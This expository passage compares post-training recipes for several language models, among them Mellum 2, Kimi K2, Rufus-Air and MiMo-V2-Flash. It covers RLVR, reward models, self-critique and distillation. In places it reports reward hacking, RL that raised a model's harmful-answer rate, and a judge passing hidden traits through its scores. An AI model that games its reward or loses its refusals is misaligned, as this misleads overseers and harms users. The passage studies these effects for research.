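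But a small share of compute is weak evidence that preferences matter less. If a developer kept the same number of chat prompts while other tasks grew longer, chat's share of compute would fall without any change in how the model learned to chat. Lambert still lists preference tuning among the three main post-training methods, and notes that reinforcement learning relies heavily on LLM graders where answers can't be verified. Models built with little or no preference tuning are better evidence.

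### Mellum 2: no reward model

JetBrains released Mellum 2 in May 2026 to write and edit code, call tools and answer programmers' questions inside an editor. The model has 12 billion parameters and uses 2.5 billion of them for each token. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions, an Instruct model that answers directly and a Thinking model that reasons first. Both went through SFT and then RLVR, with no preference tuning in between.

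Kojic and colleagues say they chose RLVR because every training prompt has an unambiguous check that a program can run. This meant they did not need a reward model, "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal". The roughly 260,000 prompts covered code, mathematics, tool use, instruction following, logical reasoning and factual knowledge, but not open-ended conversation.

The description of the checks is slightly too strong, because JetBrains' verification system also includes an LLM judge for free-form answers. The judge is close to a program if it only compares answers with a reference, but not if it grades their quality. Kojic and colleagues do not say which it did or how many prompts it graded.

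JetBrains also wrote one of its style preferences as a rule. In an early run, the Instruct model began to reason aloud in its answers, with phrases such as "Wait, perhaps I missed a case". The team then reduced the reward for correct answers that contained many words like "wait", "actually" and "hmm". Near the end of training, the average mathematics answer contained 7.3 such words without the penalty and 0.6 with it. DeepSeek had handled R1's language mixing in much the same way.

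The table compares both versions before and after reinforcement learning. For the developer prompts, GPT-5.2 judged Mellum's answers against those of an older 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Test | Instruct, SFT | Instruct, RL | Thinking, SFT | Thinking, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use (BFCL v3) | 43.1 | 66.3 | 60.5 | 69.4 |
| Mathematics (AIME) | 29.9 | 41.7 | 20.0 | 58.4 |
| Developer prompts (win rate) | 66.7 | 68.1 | 64.4 | 69.5 |
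| General questions (MixEval) | 62.9 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 66.9 |
| Challenging false premises (BS-Bench) | 24.0 | 18.0 | 14.0 | 15.0 |
| Harmful answers (HarmBench, lower is better) | 8.4 | 23.1 | 12.2 | 20.6 |
| Answering safe prompts (XSTest) | 78.3 | 81.2 | 90.8 | 89.6 |

Mellum 2 converses well within its specialty. Its Thinking model scored 69.5% on developer prompts, ahead of the reasoning versions of Qwen3.5-9B (56.7%) and the 14-billion-parameter Ministral 3 (63.8%). Most of this ability was present after SFT. Reinforcement learning improved skills that could be checked far more than it improved conversation, and the Instruct model's conversation scores hardly changed.

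Mellum 2 is much worse than Qwen3.5-9B at challenging a false premise, with final scores of 18 and 15 against 61 and 70 for the two Qwen versions. Kojic and colleagues suspect that their training leans towards compliance. Olmo 3 7B went through DPO and still scored only 22 and 23, so the lack of preference tuning may not explain Mellum 2's low scores. Preference tuning probably helps with this only if the judges reward answers that correct the user.

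The safety result is more worrying, because reinforcement learning raised the Instruct model's rate of harmful answers from 8.4% to 23.1%. Kojic and colleagues compare this with the known tendency of preference optimization to weaken refusals, but their recipe doesn't use any. A simpler explanation is that none of the six subject areas rewarded refusing harmful requests, and the objective had no KL penalty to keep the model close to its SFT behaviour. If so, a developer who drops preference tuning still needs some reward or penalty that protects refusals.

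### Kimi K2: the model as its own critic

A general assistant is also asked for things no program can check, such as a poem or advice. For these requests, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had its Kimi K2 model judge its own answers, as DeepSeek later did with V4. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), K2 writes several answers to a prompt, then ranks them by comparing pairs against rubrics.

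K2 ranks answers using three kinds of rubric. Core rubrics express the values Moonshot wants in an assistant, prescriptive rubrics are meant to prevent reward hacking, and Moonshot's data team wrote others for particular kinds of instruction. Some criteria are mandatory, but K2 can otherwise weigh the rubrics against its own "internal priors", so a reader of the rubrics can't be sure how it will rank two answers.

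The rewards then enter this loss, which Moonshot minimizes over groups of K answers:

loss = average over i of (r(x, y_i) − r̄(x) − τ · log(π(y_i|x) / π_old(y_i|x)))²

Here r̄(x) is the group's average reward, π_old is the policy that wrote the answers, and τ is a positive constant that plays the part of β in the standard objective. The loss for one answer is zero when

π(y_i|x) = π_old(y_i|x) · exp((r(x, y_i) − r̄(x)) / τ)

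This is the formula for the optimal policy, with the group's average reward replacing the term that contains Z(x). If τ is 0.5, an answer that scores 1 above the average should become e² (about 7.4) times as likely. An incorrect judgement by the critic changes this target as much as a correct one does. Because each update compares the model with the policy that generated the latest answers, τ limits each update but not how far the model can drift over many updates.

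Moonshot keeps training the critic during reinforcement learning, using K2's answers to prompts with verifiable rewards. It argues that this grounds the critic's more subjective judgements in objective results. The training should help the critic detect false claims and broken arguments in an essay, but it is less likely to help with judging which of two condolence letters is kinder, because whether a mathematics answer is correct has no bearing on kindness. Moonshot appears not to have compared this critic with one without the extra training.

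K2's recipe needs less human judgement but still uses some. Before reinforcement learning, Moonshot taught the model to judge by running SFT on public and in-house preference datasets, though it does not say how many of the preferences came from people. People also wrote rubrics and the first set of safety prompts. Moonshot added hand-selected examples to the reinforcement-learning objective so that the model would not forget them, much as OpenAI mixed pretraining text into InstructGPT's objective.

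Less is known about how the method developed after K2. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) focuses on extending the model to images. Lambert and Timbers summarize K2.5's post-training as SFT on text followed by reinforcement learning on coding, vision, reasoning and agentic tasks, a list that doesn't include open-ended chat. *Kimi K3* (2026) introduces a 2.8-trillion-parameter model and lists "general" first among the areas its reinforcement learning covers. Open-ended tasks are therefore probably still part of the training, but the list doesn't show whether K3 still acts as its own critic.

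### GLM-5 and MiMo-V2-Flash: general stages and specialist teachers

The agentic training recipe for GLM-5, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in February 2026, still includes a separate stage for general requests. Lambert and Timbers outline the recipe as SFT followed by reinforcement learning on reasoning, then on agentic tasks, and finally on general ones, with distillation between stages. DeepSeek and Microsoft also left their broadest training until last for R1 and MAI-Thinking-1. The GLM-5 outline doesn't specify who or what judges the general answers, so it's unclear how much human judgement that stage uses.

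The electronics company Xiaomi trained MiMo-V2-Flash without a general stage at the end. It started with SFT, then trained about six specialist teachers and merged them into one student through on-policy distillation, as DeepSeek and NVIDIA later did. Lambert says OpenAI's latest GPT models also use this method, but he cites no source.

The list of stages for such a recipe can leave out preference tuning that happened earlier, when the teachers were trained. Lambert and Timbers note that MiMo's teachers went through "older style" post-training, which could include a reward model or preference pairs, but they don't describe each teacher's rewards. If a teacher learned from preferences, those preferences reach the student indirectly, as in DeepSeek-V4.

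*Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes distillation as consolidation as well as a way to make models smaller. Consolidation here means preserving useful behaviour and passing it from one stage or model to the next.

### Rufus-Air: a borrowed reward model

Amazon's Rufus-Air shows what a short preference stage can add when the developer collects no new labels. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) started from Z.ai's 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air-Base and trained it in eight stages. The stages began with SFT, continued with reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding, instruction following and three kinds of agentic task, and ended with RLHF.

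The team ordered the stages largely by how easily a policy could exploit their rewards. Stages scored by tests or known answers came early, and the stage that used a reward model came last, so the policy had less time to find the reward model's errors. The exception was instruction following, whose reward came from an LLM judge with a rubric. It ran early because the model could already meet much of the rubric, and the team saw no serious reward hacking there.

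The agentic stages provide some evidence for JetBrains' worry about noise. In web search, an LLM judge gave partial credit and sometimes gave the same answer different grades. GRPO normally divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, so one successful answer among 16 gets an advantage of 3.75 whether it beat the others by 1 point or by 0.1. The researchers compared two runs that differed only in this division, and the run without it scored higher on held-out questions at every matched evaluation. A noisy judge is therefore more usable when the algorithm doesn't magnify small differences in its scores.

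For RLHF, the team used Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a public scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, a dataset of crowdworker conversations that Anthropic collected for its 2022 assistant. Removing records with empty or otherwise unusable answers left 75,815 prompts. The team ignored the dataset's answers and labels and used the reward model to score new answers from Rufus-Air.

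### Where the borrowed model failed

The researchers found that the reward model was unreliable on several kinds of prompt. When they trained on HelpSteer3, which has more varied and complex instructions, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. The reward model also could not reliably verify whether an answer met a set of complex constraints, so the team left out instruction-following and agentic prompts. Training on all of HH-RLHF, before they removed the unusable records, noticeably harmed coding and instruction following.

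The HelpSteer3 failure would have been hard to predict from the recorded pairs. The reward model scored the preferred answers in that dataset an average of 6.7 points above the rejected ones, a wider gap than in either of the other two datasets the team considered. A reward model can apparently separate recorded answers well and still be unreliable on answers from a new policy.

Chang and colleagues also wanted shorter answers, because responses had grown longer in the earlier stages without becoming correspondingly more useful. They added a linear penalty for answers over a certain length, but applied it only when the raw score was positive. They don't explain why, but it may be that the penalty shrinks scores towards zero, so applying it to a negative score would reward extra length.

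Because of the exception, the penalty depends on an arbitrary zero point. Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, so adding 5 to every score would leave the model's predicted preferences unchanged but would expose more long answers to the penalty. This could matter here, since even the preferred answers in HH-RLHF average −4.2. Rufus-Air's answers may well have scored higher, but the team does not report how many were subject to the penalty.

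Even so, the stage had a large effect on chat. The final model comes from just 29 iterations of RLHF. The table compares it with the checkpoint before RLHF and with Z.ai's finished version of the same base model. The scores are Claude Sonnet 4's judgments of the answers.

| Arena-Hard v2 | Rufus-Air before RLHF | Rufus-Air after RLHF | Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts | 83.1 | 89.1 | 55.0 |
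| Creative writing | 38.6 | 53.0 | 60.3 |

In the team's checks during the stage, scores on mathematics and instruction following changed by no more than 1.3 points, so the chat gains came without an obvious decline in the skills those tests cover.

The first column provides some of the best evidence against preference tuning, but also shows the limits of that evidence. Before RLHF, Rufus-Air was already 28 points ahead of Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air on hard prompts but almost 22 behind on creative writing. RLHF closed about two-thirds of that gap, and creative writing is the only reported benchmark on which the finished Rufus-Air trails GLM-4.5-Air. Chang and colleagues note that they have not tried a reward model tuned for style, which might have helped more. The SFT data and other stages differ between the two recipes, so preference tuning may not explain all of the original gap.

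### Preferences inherited from other models

Rufus-Air involved "no newly commissioned human annotation", but earlier judgements still shaped it through Skywork's reward model. That model reflects how people or AI systems judged its training pairs. It is also built on Qwen3, another company's language model.

Preference data also influences the model indirectly through the SFT data. Amazon used 17 public datasets as released, and several contain answers written by other models, including DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. R1's last 400 training steps used preference rewards, and K2 had learned from preference data how to judge responses. Chang and colleagues call these models upstream dependencies rather than teachers, because Amazon did not generate the answers. That distinction matters for reproducing the recipe, but an answer has the same effect in SFT whether Amazon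 or someone else generated it.

Verma's advice similarly depends on earlier training. The book's usual path starts from an instruct model, which another developer has already trained to follow instructions. Such models have often gone through preference tuning, so a team that goes straight to RLVR may be skipping a stage that the original developer has already completed.

Verma also makes an exception for a web agent that has to deal with users. It is trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, because it needs to behave acceptably as well as get the right result. The preferences for DPO can come from guardrails, which are automated checks on what the agent may do, or from outcomes in real use, so nobody has to ask people which of two answers they prefer.

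How much one model picks up from another is harder to establish. In early runs, Mellum 2 consistently named Google as its developer, although JetBrains had used no Google models to generate synthetic data. The error must have come from another source, perhaps text on the web. The case shows that a model can pick up another model's habits without its developers intending it, though a false identity isn't a preference.

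*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a judge can also pass traits to the model in training through its scores. The experiments were far from a full training run, using GRPO for 80 steps on answers of at most 64 tokens. Still, they make it less safe to assume that a borrowed judge transmits only the quality its developers meant it to measure.

The best evidence that distillation can transfer preferences comes from Nemotron-Cascade 2, where distilling from a group of teachers that included one trained with RLHF improved creative writing about as much as RLHF itself. That transfer was deliberate, while Rufus-Air's SFT data was a less direct route. Much of that data is mathematics, code and tool use, which may carry little information about how people like a letter or a story to read. Rufus-Air's low creative-writing score before RLHF suggests that whatever it had inherited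 by then was not enough.

The inheritance argument can also be taken too far, because pretraining text is full of human opinions about good and bad writing, so every language model inherits human preferences in the broadest sense. A team that can download a good reward model or a well-tuned starting model may not need to collect its own comparisons. The developer of the strongest model doesn't benefit in the same way, since it has no stronger model to borrow from, and older preferences may not cover the new kinds of answer its model writes.

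R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained without SFT or preference rewards, comes closest to a reasoning model with no inherited preference tuning. RLVR alone did not make it good at conversation. But SFT on a few thousand examples closed about 40% of the AlpacaEval gap between R1-Zero and the finished R1, so much of what was missing could be learned from examples, without preference comparisons.
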